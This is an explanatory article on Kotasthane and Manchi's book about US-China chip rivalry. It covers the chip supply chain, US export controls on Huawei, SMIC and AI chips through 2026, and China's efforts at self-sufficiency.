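# Abhiram Manchi and Pranay Kotasthane on US-China chip rivalry and export controls

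## The book, its authors and the supply chain they describe

Semiconductors, or chips, are small pieces of treated silicon that process and store data in phones, cars, weapons and data centres. American firms design many of the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of them, and China depends on both. Since the late 2010s, the US government has used export controls to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, from Chinese firms. These controls forbid the sale of specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), Pranay Kotasthane and Abhiram Manchi, two former chip engineers from India, explain how states came to compete over an industry that few outsiders had thought about. They also doubt that anyone can cut a country off from it for long.

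Kotasthane joined Texas Instruments in Bangalore in 2007 and left engineering after seven years for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank and school of public policy. In *The Semiconductor Wars*, episode 358 of Amit Varma's podcast *The Seen and the Unseen* (late 2023), he said that US restrictions on two Chinese telecoms firms, first ZTE and then Huawei in 2019, drew him back to the subject. He had thought of chips as a commodity, but now they were part of foreign policy. He built a course about them, which Manchi took. Manchi had worked at Cypress and then at the German firm Infineon after it bought Cypress. On the last slide of the course, Kotasthane asked whether anyone wanted to help write a book, and Manchi responded. Over the next two and a half years, they talked online every Monday at 9 p.m. and met in person once.

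According to Kotasthane, Manchi wrote much of the history, while he wrote the frameworks in the last chapter and the comparison of China, the Soviet Union and India. Chris Miller's better-known *Chip War* came out as they were finishing their first draft. In Kotasthane's view, Miller follows individuals, whereas he and Manchi ask why some states become good at innovation and others do not. They also wanted an Indian voice on the subject.

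Reviews were favourable, with reservations. Kumar (2024), in *Semiconductor Geopolitics*, called the last chapter, which sets out the authors' scheme of what states can do with chips ("siliconcraft"), the highlight. Kumar also found it hard to disagree with their conclusion that the billions now going into new factories will buy only a slightly more diverse supply chain, but thought they overrated open-source chip designs. Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Geo-economics on the frontline*, wrote that they left the future "somewhat undecided". *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?*, a January 2026 review from Kotasthane's own Takshashila Institution, found the chapters "disjointed at times". The authors divided the chapters between them, which may explain this.

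### From blueprint to finished chip

The basic part of a chip is the transistor, a tiny switch in which a current in one place controls the current in another. An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon with the connections built in. Before integrated circuits, engineers had to wire transistors together one by one, and past a certain number the wiring failed.

Manchi divides chipmaking into three stages, starting with design. A team at Apple, say, lists what the next phone chip has to do and describes this in a specialised programming language. The team then uses electronic design automation (EDA) software to place and connect billions of transistors. Designers seldom start from scratch, since they can license ready-made blocks from firms such as Arm in Britain.

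The next stage is fabrication, in which a factory, or fab, prints the blueprint onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The features are so small that a speck of dust can cause a short circuit, so the work takes place in clean rooms. Each wafer carries many chips, some of which will not work. The share that work is called the yield, and a plant with a poor yield loses money however good its machines are. In the last stage, assembly, another plant encloses the bare silicon in a protective package, adds external connections and tests it.

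Design needs many engineers, fabrication needs capital and assembly needs cheap labour, so the stages ended up in different countries. Anulekha Nandi of India's Observer Research Foundation cites estimates that the direct supply chain for each segment of the industry involves about 25 countries on average, and that inputs travel some 25,000 miles and cross 70 or more borders before they reach a product.

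### Two laws that split the industry

Wages alone don't explain why whole companies gave up making their own chips. Kotasthane's explanation uses two rules of thumb. One is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. Kotasthane says the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since 1965, which is slightly wrong, though the error doesn't affect his argument. Moore recalled in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* that his original plot showed a doubling every year, and that he extended the trend for another decade to predict a thousandfold rise. He changed the period to two years only in 1975, according to the encyclopaedia article *Moore's law*.

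The other rule, Rock's law, is that the cost of building a fab doubles about every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. If both rules hold for twenty years, ten doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a thousand, and five doublings multiply the cost of the fab by 32. Each transistor becomes far cheaper, but only for a firm that can sell enough chips to pay for the fab, and fewer firms can do so as the cost rises. A single advanced fab now costs more than $10 billion, and capital spending typically takes 30 to 50 per cent of revenue at TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Research has also become more expensive. Carnegie India (2023) cites an estimate that keeping up the pace of Moore's law takes eighteen times the resources it took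 in 1970.

In the early decades every chip company did everything itself. In the 1980s Taiwanese firms offered to take over the manufacturing. This split the work between foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and fabless companies, which design chips but own no factory. A foundry pools orders from many customers to keep its plant busy, and a fabless company avoids the cost of building a plant, which doubles every four years. Nvidia and Apple are fabless, and TSMC makes their chips. Kotasthane said on The Seen and the Unseen that Taiwan also accepted the pollution from chipmaking when Americans no longer wanted it.

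He applies the same arithmetic to governments. In a 2021 Scroll.in interview, *Pranay Kotasthane makes the case for the Quad to take on China*, he imagined the US government successfully bringing TSMC's manufacturing to America. Within three or four years the technology would be old, and the government would have to pay again for what is nearly a new factory. He doubted that even the United States could keep this up, and fabrication is only one stage of the supply chain.

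### How specialisation made denial possible

This degree of specialisation left some steps with only one or two suppliers. Kotasthane said three US companies dominate the EDA tools used in chip design. Manchi named two, Cadence and Synopsys, and said every firm designing at the leading edge has to use one or the other.

The tightest bottleneck in fabrication is the EUV lithography machine, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells it, and Manchi put the price at $180 million to $200 million apiece. To develop the machine, ASML needed 15 to 20 years of funding from governments and chipmakers such as Intel, along with parts from suppliers across the world. A newcomer would have to rebuild that network of firms in addition to building the machine.

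The third narrow point is the leading-edge foundry. Kotasthane said in 2021 that Taiwan took nearly 73 per cent of the world's contract foundry revenue. In *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* ("aatmanirbhar" means self-reliant), Kotasthane (2025) wrote that Taiwan accounted for over 60 per cent of advanced chips. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a decline.

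No government designed this supply chain to hurt another, and for decades buyers had no reason to ask where a chip came from. But a government with authority over the only supplier of a step can withhold that step from everyone downstream. Kotasthane likes Harvard professor Willy Shih's description of the chain as "a transcontinental relay race with hidden hurdles". Governments have learned to create such obstacles deliberately. The US export controls of October 2022 reach Chinese firms through these same tools, machines and foundries.

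### Why "meta-critical"

Governments already had long lists of critical technologies. Kotasthane and Manchi call chips "meta-critical", meaning that other critical technologies depend on them. They also name three pressures that came together around 2020.

The geopolitical pressure begins with the rivalry between the United States and China. In Kotasthane's view, Washington chose to compete over chips because America was strong there and China was weak, whereas China had caught up in several other technologies, including 5G networks. Fear of a war over Taiwan adds to this pressure. His 2021 account also cites the worry that a foreign supplier might hide spying circuits in hardware.

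The economic pressure would exist without any rivalry. When the pandemic began, demand for car chips collapsed, and manufacturers gave the capacity to laptops and data centres. The supply chain had been built for low cost and had little slack anywhere, so when car sales recovered, carmakers could not get parts. The shortage worsened after an earthquake in Japan in February 2021, a fire at one of the largest factories of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, and a drought in Taiwan that led the authorities to cut water to a chipmaking hub, according to Carnegie India.

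The technological pressure is that better AI, faster mobile networks and self-driving cars all depend on better chips. Strictly, only this one of the three pressures justifies the prefix "meta", because a fragile supply chain and a hostile neighbour would make oil or wheat critical in the ordinary sense. Chips differ because a state that withholds them slows its rival in many fields at once, which also makes denial so tempting.

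### Two earlier contests

Kotasthane and Manchi treat the present rivalry as the third in which the United States has fought over technology, after the Cold War and a trade conflict with Japan. They explain why states spend so heavily at such moments with the political scientist Mark Taylor's term "creative insecurity", a condition in which external economic and military threats outweigh internal political and economic divisions. Kotasthane reasons that research money always has other uses, and that a democracy would rather spend it on living standards unless it faces an outside threat. His example is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, after which Washington put more than $100 million into education and research and set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. In a passage that Bhattacharjee quotes, Kotasthane and Manchi expect the same insecurity to produce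 "nonlinear breakthroughs this decade".

The concept explains spending better than it explains success, because the Soviet Union was about as threatened as the United States and still fell behind. The Soviet government built a semiconductor city, Zelenograd, and gave its scientists American chips to copy, which kept them a step behind. Funding rose and fell with each leadership, equipment and materials often had to be smuggled in, and the armed forces were the only customer. Kotasthane gives the most weight to the lack of other customers. A military needs perhaps a few thousand chips a year, far too few to pay for the next generation of machines, so a chip industry that does not sell to consumers runs out of money.

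American firms also started out selling to the military, but in Manchi's account the state kept spreading knowledge beyond the firms that produced it. Contractors filed quarterly reports that their rivals could read. An antitrust case gave anyone access to some 7,000 patents from Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory where the transistor was invented. Start-ups used these reports and patents and looked for commercial buyers.

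The authors take the Soviet case as a lesson about state-run industry. A supporter of export controls could argue instead that the Soviet Union fell behind in chips because it was denied equipment and had to smuggle it in. The two causes can't be separated in the Soviet case. Kotasthane's best evidence for his reading is India, where state-owned chip firms also stagnated even though they had technology transfers from the West.

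Japan was an ally, and its dispute with the United States was over market share. The United States had helped build up Japanese electronics with open access to technology, seed money and joint ventures. By the 1980s Japanese firms were making memory chips at better yields and lower prices than their American rivals. Memory chips store data and are simpler to produce than logic chips, which do the computing. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments complained of dumping. The Reagan administration responded with price floors and tariffs, which Kumar puts at 100 per cent, and pressed Japan to let foreign chips take 20 per cent of its market. Buyers in both countries paid more. South Korean firms then undercut both American and Japanese chipmakers and took the memory business. Washington also gave a consortium of American chipmakers $100 million a year for five years, with mixed results in Manchi's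 view. Intel built its later business on logic chips, which no official had planned.

Manchi and Kotasthane see mixed results from the episode. American and Japanese memory makers both lost ground to South Korea, yet Manchi thinks the conflict improved American technology overall, and Kotasthane credits it with pushing Intel towards logic chips. The precedent has limits as a guide to China, because Washington was restricting what Japan could sell, whereas the present controls restrict what China can buy. South Korea could also step in because memory chips were comparatively easy to make, and no one is ready to step in as an alternative supplier of EUV machines.

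### What an invader of Taiwan would get

Fear that China might seize Taiwan, and TSMC with it, drives much of the money that governments now put into fabs. Kotasthane thinks China would gain little from seizing TSMC. He argued on The Seen and the Unseen that the company's advantage is a recipe for high yields, which its engineers have refined over 30 to 40 years and which depends on people and routines. Machines from ASML and materials from Japan would also stop arriving after an invasion. The book cites TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who said the plants would be unusable without their staff and daily collaboration with foreign suppliers.

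People with chipmaking knowledge can take it out of Taiwan. TSMC is building plants in the United States and Japan, and Kotasthane expects its engineers to set up alternatives abroad. He therefore thinks politicians overstate Taiwan's importance to the industry, and he points out that alarm about Taiwan helps Intel when it asks Washington for subsidies.

Not everyone in Beijing seems to share this view. The India Forum's *Semiconductor War that is Shaping the World* cites Chinese government analysts who publicly argued that "we must seize TSMC" if tensions with America grow. They may be wrong about what China would gain, but a mistaken belief can still lead to war, and an invader might be content to deprive others of the chips.

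Kotasthane argues more convincingly about what China could gain than about what the rest of the world could lose. He concedes that there would be a shock, and he wrote in 2025 that an invasion could disrupt industries worldwide. In the same article he estimated that India's planned fab, which will use a much older and easier process, needs at least four years to begin production. Replacements for TSMC's best plants would be unlikely to come sooner unless they were already well under way when the war began.

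## US measures against Huawei, SMIC and China's advanced chip industry

Huawei lost access to Taiwan's best fabs in 2020, when the US Commerce Department changed one of its rules and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers. The first Trump administration aimed such measures at individual companies, and the Biden administration extended them to China's whole advanced chip industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares this expansion with the Western embargo on military technology for the Soviet bloc.

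### ZTE and the Entity List

The telecoms firm ZTE had shipped American goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, while the Commerce Department held a seven-year ban on selling it American chips in reserve. The department imposed the ban in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. On The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane dated the ban to 2017, a year too early.

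The ban on ZTE was a punishment for breaking sanctions. It took the form of a denial order, which forbids a company to take part in any trade in goods covered by US export rules. ZTE could not work without American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the order in July, once ZTE had paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow.

The US added Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, to the Entity List in May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, described how the list works in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). To list an organisation, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must find "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone selling it an item covered by US export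 rules then needs a licence. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal.

According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the department still justified the listing by Huawei's evasion of sanctions on Iran.

### How a US rule binds a Taiwanese factory

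Suppose HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, sends TSMC its blueprint for a phone chip. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, partly on American machines, and ships it to Huawei in China, so the chip never enters the United States.

This sale was still legal after the 2019 listing. US export rules covered American goods, and foreign goods if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of their value. A TSMC chip contained far less than that. The value of the American machines used to make the chip did not count, because they were not part of it.

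The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by basing US jurisdiction on how a chip was made. A foreign-made item can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is itself such a product. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied a version of this rule to chips designed by Huawei. TSMC then took no new orders from Huawei and ended shipments to it in mid-September, when the grace period ran out.

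Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies, so in August 2020 the department extended the rule to chips made with American technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale. Perth USAsia Centre's *Understanding microchips Part 2* (2024) notes that this covered almost any chip, because the industry relies heavily on American software. Huawei had to sell part of its smartphone and server business, and China's 5G network fell behind schedule.

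American officials can restrict what a Taiwanese factory's suppliers sell to it, even though they have no authority over the factory itself. If TSMC had ignored the rule, Washington could have cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. TSMC also earned most of its revenue from American customers. The rule would have much less force against a fab that used no American equipment and had no American customers, but in 2020 no such fab could make an advanced chip.

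Huawei's obvious alternative was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. The US Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 for supporting China's military modernisation. Licence applications for equipment needed only at process nodes of 10 nm and below would face a presumption of denial, and the department would judge other requests case by case. The Trump administration had also pressed the Dutch government to block ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China, and the company never delivered one.

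The SMIC listing was weaker than it looked. Much of the equipment for 14 nm chips can also make smaller features if the fab repeats some of the steps, so a ban on tools used only for the newest nodes leaves a lot out. Huawei returned to the 5G phone market in 2023 with a HiSilicon chip that SMIC had made, as CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* describes. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

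### The rules of October 7, 2022

At the end of August 2022, the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. The full policy followed on October 7. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it the most expansive export control action in decades. The rules applied to China as a whole, so a buyer no longer had to be individually listed to be covered.

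The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the export controls. It said advanced chips help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and run the systems it uses to watch its own citizens. The bureau also argued that because the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, exporters often can't tell where an item will end up, which makes even a sale to an ordinary commercial company suspect.

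The limit on AI chips had two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for moving data on and off the chip. The bureau cared about this speed because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

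Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. It exceeded the first limit by 4 per cent and met the second exactly, so the bureau very probably had this chip in mind when it set the limits. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same score but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The slower links made almost no difference to customers who used one chip at a time, but reduced speed somewhat for those who joined thousands together.

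The foreign direct product rule applied here too, so a chip needed a licence even if it was made in Taiwan. The bureau also required Chinese firms that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad to get a US licence before sending the technology out of China, if the design met the limits and they had used certain American software. This extended the treatment Huawei had received in 2020 to every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips.

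A separate control covered goods that buyers would use for supercomputers. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including universities, national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Suppliers now needed a licence to send these organisations foreign-made parts produced with American technology.

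For chip factories, the bureau set three limits:

| Type of chip | A Chinese fab fell under the controls if it made |
|---|---|
| Logic | Chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch, a measure of spacing, of 18 nm or less |
| NAND (storage memory) | Chips with 128 or more layers |

An exporter who knew that goods were going to such a fab needed a licence for any item covered by US export rules, including ordinary spare parts. Officials would normally refuse the licence, but they reviewed applications individually for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

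The last part of the controls covered "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies. American law already restricted them from helping foreign weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. From October 12 they needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, whether or not they knew of any military use. Support included servicing machines that contained no American technology, so an American engineer needed a licence to repair a Japanese tool in an advanced Chinese fab. *The United States Announces Export Controls* reports that many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. It also cites a 40 per cent fall in China's imports of chipmaking equipment that November.

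### From outpacing to denial

Kotasthane and Manchi distinguish outpacing a rival, which means staying ahead without cutting it off, from denial, which means keeping a technology from it. Kotasthane read the October 2022 rules as a move from outpacing China to denying it advanced chips. *The US and China are battling for semiconductor supremacy*, a Hindustan Times article of October 29, 2022 on the Takshashila Institution's website, described the geopolitical effect of the controls as perhaps the most significant. It argued that both countries' chip industries might recover, but that the move was "a critical juncture in technology geopolitics".

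Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a change of policy in a speech on September 16, three weeks before the rules came out. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and Washington was doing both. In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American chip manufacturing, research and training. The October rules were meant to hold China back. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022) that they aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make advanced chips.

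The limits on factories are the best evidence for Kotasthane's reading. TSMC had been producing 16 nm chips since 2015 and was about to start on 3 nm, four generations later. SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips since 2019, and the United States set its limit at a level SMIC had already reached. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would have had little reason to interfere with 14 nm production. The bureau also wrote that the ability to produce such chips within China would itself be contrary to American interests, an objection that would apply however far ahead the United States was.

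The A800 is a counterexample. For a year Washington let Nvidia sell China this chip, which had the full computing power of the A100. That looks more like handicapping China than denying it advanced chips. The bureau may have misjudged the limit, since it closed the gap at the first opportunity. Even so, Chinese buyers in 2022 faced much stricter controls on chipmaking machines than on chips.

On The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane also reasoned that American planners must have foreseen losses for their own consumers and companies and "have chosen geopolitics" over the gains from trade. This is a reasonable inference. Nvidia had told investors in August that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. The bureau acknowledged that its rules might disrupt companies' business and issued a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, for firms that assembled or tested chips in China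 for customers elsewhere. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, likewise finds that the Biden administration appeared willing to accept some costs for domestic industry, but goes further than Kotasthane in calling many of the measures counterproductive.

### Tighter limits, 2023 and 2024

The US controls on chipmaking machines depended on cooperation from allies. The article in the *American Journal of International Law* pointed out that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could make the American rules ineffective by building equipment without US technology and selling it to China. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the generation before EUV. A fab can use these machines to make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures.

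On October 17, 2023, the bureau rewrote the limits on AI chips. It dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and the A800 could no longer be sold to China without one. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Without the density rule, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones and sold them together.

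Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The bureau had also created a lower tier, for which sellers had to notify the government in advance. For a chip of this density, that tier began at a score of 2,400, just above the H20's.

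| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Licence for China, October 2022 limits | Licence for China, October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

The 2023 limits did not take memory into account. The H20 has less than half the computing power of the A100 but reads its memory twice as fast. Much of a trained AI model's time generating an answer is spent fetching data from memory, so the H20 was good for running models but poor for training them.

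In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Only two South Korean companies and the American firm Micron made the advanced kinds in quantity. The same package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines built abroad. Japan and the Netherlands were among the exempt countries because they had their own controls. Some SMIC plants came under a separate foreign direct product rule, four years after the company was first put on the Entity List.

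### Sales on terms, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the second Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, closing the gap in the export controls that had allowed those sales. In July it reversed itself and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit that had kept the A100 out of China. In January 2026 the bureau put the terms into a rule. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The seller had to show that exports would not leave American buyers short, and could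 ship to China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Trump's approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

In Manchi and Kotasthane's terms, this was a step back from denial towards outpacing. China could buy a chip about one generation old while American companies bought the current one, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. The revenue share fits neither category, and a payment to the US Treasury does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China.

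At the start of 2026, Washington was treating the equipment that makes advanced chips more strictly than some of the chips themselves. Foreign-owned plants in China had needed American permission for equipment since 2022, when Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received one-year licences. Washington later gave them standing permission, withdrew it at the end of 2025 and went back to annual approvals for 2026.

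The administration had also tried to close a loophole in the Entity List. Because a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, suppliers could often sell to a listed company's subsidiary without a licence if the subsidiary wasn't on the list itself. On September 29, 2025, the bureau issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. The rule combines listed parties' stakes, so it would cover a company in which two listed firms each owned a quarter of the shares.

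The Bureau of Industry and Security's 50 percent Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before Washington suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled that the suspension would be extended, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with Beijing, according to Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued that November, extended it through January 10, 2027. China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities for two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In 2022 the bureau had defended its controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy, including human rights, but by late 2026 Washington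 was bargaining with Beijing over at least one of its controls.

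## China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips

In 1956, nine years after the invention of the transistor, Mao Zedong's government, which was pursuing self-reliance, made semiconductors part of a state plan. Kotasthane said on The Seen and the Unseen that state enterprises started some production but could not keep paying for new generations of equipment, and fell behind Japan and Taiwan.

China also missed out on the technology that American companies passed to allies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It got similar access only in the 1990s, when it opened up to foreign investment and its firms learned from the American companies that set up there. Kotasthane describes this as trading markets for technology, with foreign companies bringing know-how because they wanted Chinese customers. Manchi adds that engineers who had gone to the United States came back to Asia as pay and living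 conditions improved. Richard Chang, who founded SMIC in 2000, had worked at Texas Instruments.

This way of learning has since become harder. According to Kotasthane, Intel willingly invested in Chinese fabs but stopped making new investments after 2019.

### Favourites and hybrids

The Chinese government wanted national champions, but the companies it favoured were not the ones that did best. Kotasthane and Manchi draw here on *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016) by Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's political economy. Fuller sorts technology companies in China by who runs them and who finances them.

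| Type of firm | Management | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected domestic firm | Chinese | Little state support | Too poor to upgrade |
| Favoured domestic firm, or national champion | Chinese | Generous state support | Little pressure to spend it well |
| Multinational | Foreign | Foreign | Well run, but not committed to developing technology in China |
| Hybrid | Chinese | Foreign | Under pressure to perform, and committed to China |

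State banks rarely let a favoured firm fail, so its managers can waste money for years. Foreign investors are more likely to cut off funding. Multinationals face the same discipline from investors, but they can keep their best research at home, whereas the managers of hybrid firms intend to build the technology in China.

Fuller's comparison of state champions with foreign-funded hybrids is better evidence against the champions than the failures of Mao's time are. Mao's enterprises, like the Soviet ones, were both state-run and cut off from American technology, so either could explain why they fell behind. The champions and the hybrids operated in the same country at the same time. But foreign investors choose which companies to fund, so the hybrids may have been better companies from the start.

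### Why state-run chip firms fall behind

Kotasthane found the same faults in the state-run chip industries of China, India and the Soviet Union. Their managers had little incentive to keep upgrading, and by the time a plant's products worked, they cost so much that even other state companies bought imports.

These firms also had no competition at home, because a ministry that fully funds one company sees a second as a waste of money. India had two state companies working on chips, Bharat Electronics and Semiconductor Complex Limited, until the government assigned chips to one and other components to the other. Taiwan's state laboratory instead spun off competing private companies. The third fault was an inward-looking trade policy. Governments restricted imports to save foreign currency, and engineers had to wait for a ministry to approve the machines they needed.

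SMIC began as a hybrid, with foreign investors and Chinese management. By 2026 it looked more like a national champion, though a profitable one, with state funds among its largest shareholders. Its third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and its profit more than doubled, according to Ma's (2026) article in the state-run Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC has money for new equipment because it sells to phone makers and other commercial customers, which the old state enterprises hardly did. These results are weak evidence of how its most advanced work is going, because much of the unexpected demand was for power-management, memory and controller chips, which don't need the newest process nodes.

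Kotasthane's point about competition still partly applies. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for that capacity. They have only one foundry to choose from, and SMIC can make money without improving much. Its plants ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and it was raising prices, James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

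The Chinese government seems to want more foundries. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that it has directed SMIC to license its two best processes to the rival Hua Hong group. India did the reverse with its two state companies.

The trade problem has changed most. Chinese firms want to import the best machines but now need licences from foreign governments, so their engineers face much the same delay as before. SMIC gets 90.8 per cent of its revenue from customers in China, so it also faces less of the foreign competition that Kotasthane thinks pushes chip companies to improve.

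### The open-source route

Kotasthane and Manchi saw chip technology that nobody owns as another way for China to reduce its dependence. The main example is RISC-V, an instruction set, or list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Programs built for one instruction set don't run directly on a processor that uses another. Most personal computers use x86, which Intel owns and AMD also uses, and most phones use Arm's instruction set. In Manchi's view, neither Intel nor Arm has any incentive to license its technology to China. RISC-V was developed at the University of California, and anyone can use it without paying or asking permission.

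The foundation that runs RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in late 2019, after members including Huawei, Alibaba and Qualcomm raised concerns about American trade curbs. Kumar thinks the move was right and agrees with the book that Washington can do little to stop people using a public standard. American politicians have considered restrictions anyway, which Kotasthane thinks would defeat the purpose of open source.

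Similar projects exist for other steps. OpenROAD, which started in 2018 with support from DARPA, develops open EDA tools. Kotasthane also mentioned the process design kit, a set of files that designers need to fit a chip to a particular fab's process. Fabs normally share these files only with selected customers. Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a kit and made a limited run of chips from designs outsiders submitted.

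Manchi was careful not to be "overly positive". He said open EDA tools could produce only very basic chips at first, and that open hardware was years from being as common as the Linux operating system. Kumar still thinks the book overrates open hardware. He says it is where open-source software was twenty years ago, and points out that hardware developers guard their designs much more closely than programmers do.

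Kumar has the stronger argument so far. A free instruction set saves a company from buying a licence, but the company still has to design a fast processor and find a fab that can make it. Huawei has shipped several generations of phone chips without access to the newest tools from Cadence and Synopsys. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to software that Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built for themselves. They also found signs of strain in Huawei's designs, which used a single library of standard building blocks, while TSMC's customers can mix a compact library with a faster one.

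### Small features from older machines

After the US controls of October 2022, Kotasthane told CNBC he expected China to be able to make advanced chips even without ASML's machines, but at a much lower yield, which would make the chips more expensive and less reliable, according to Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in the CNBC on U.S. export control measures*. He also expected Chinese companies to need far more capital and talent, because they would have to "reinvent the wheel".

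The first half of the forecast was fairly safe, because SMIC had started shipping 7 nm chips by 2022. Taken literally, it is still untested, since SMIC has no EUV machines but uses ASML's older immersion machines.

An immersion machine shines ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. It can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, in one exposure. The finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip are 32.5 nm apart. Repeating the exposure with the pattern slightly shifted each time can make up some of the difference.

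For the finest layers, SMIC seems to use another method. It prints lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line had two sides, so the film left behind forms twice as many lines. A second round doubles the number again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC forms the raised silicon fins of its transistors this way, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with lines 32 nm apart.

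Every extra step takes time on expensive machines, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine can print many of these layers in a single exposure.

The following example, with invented figures, shows what this does to costs. A wafer has room for 80 large chips.

| Invented example | Cost of wafer | Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
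|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature process | $10,000 | 80% | 64 | $156 |
| Same cost, poor yield | $10,000 | 30% | 24 | $417 |
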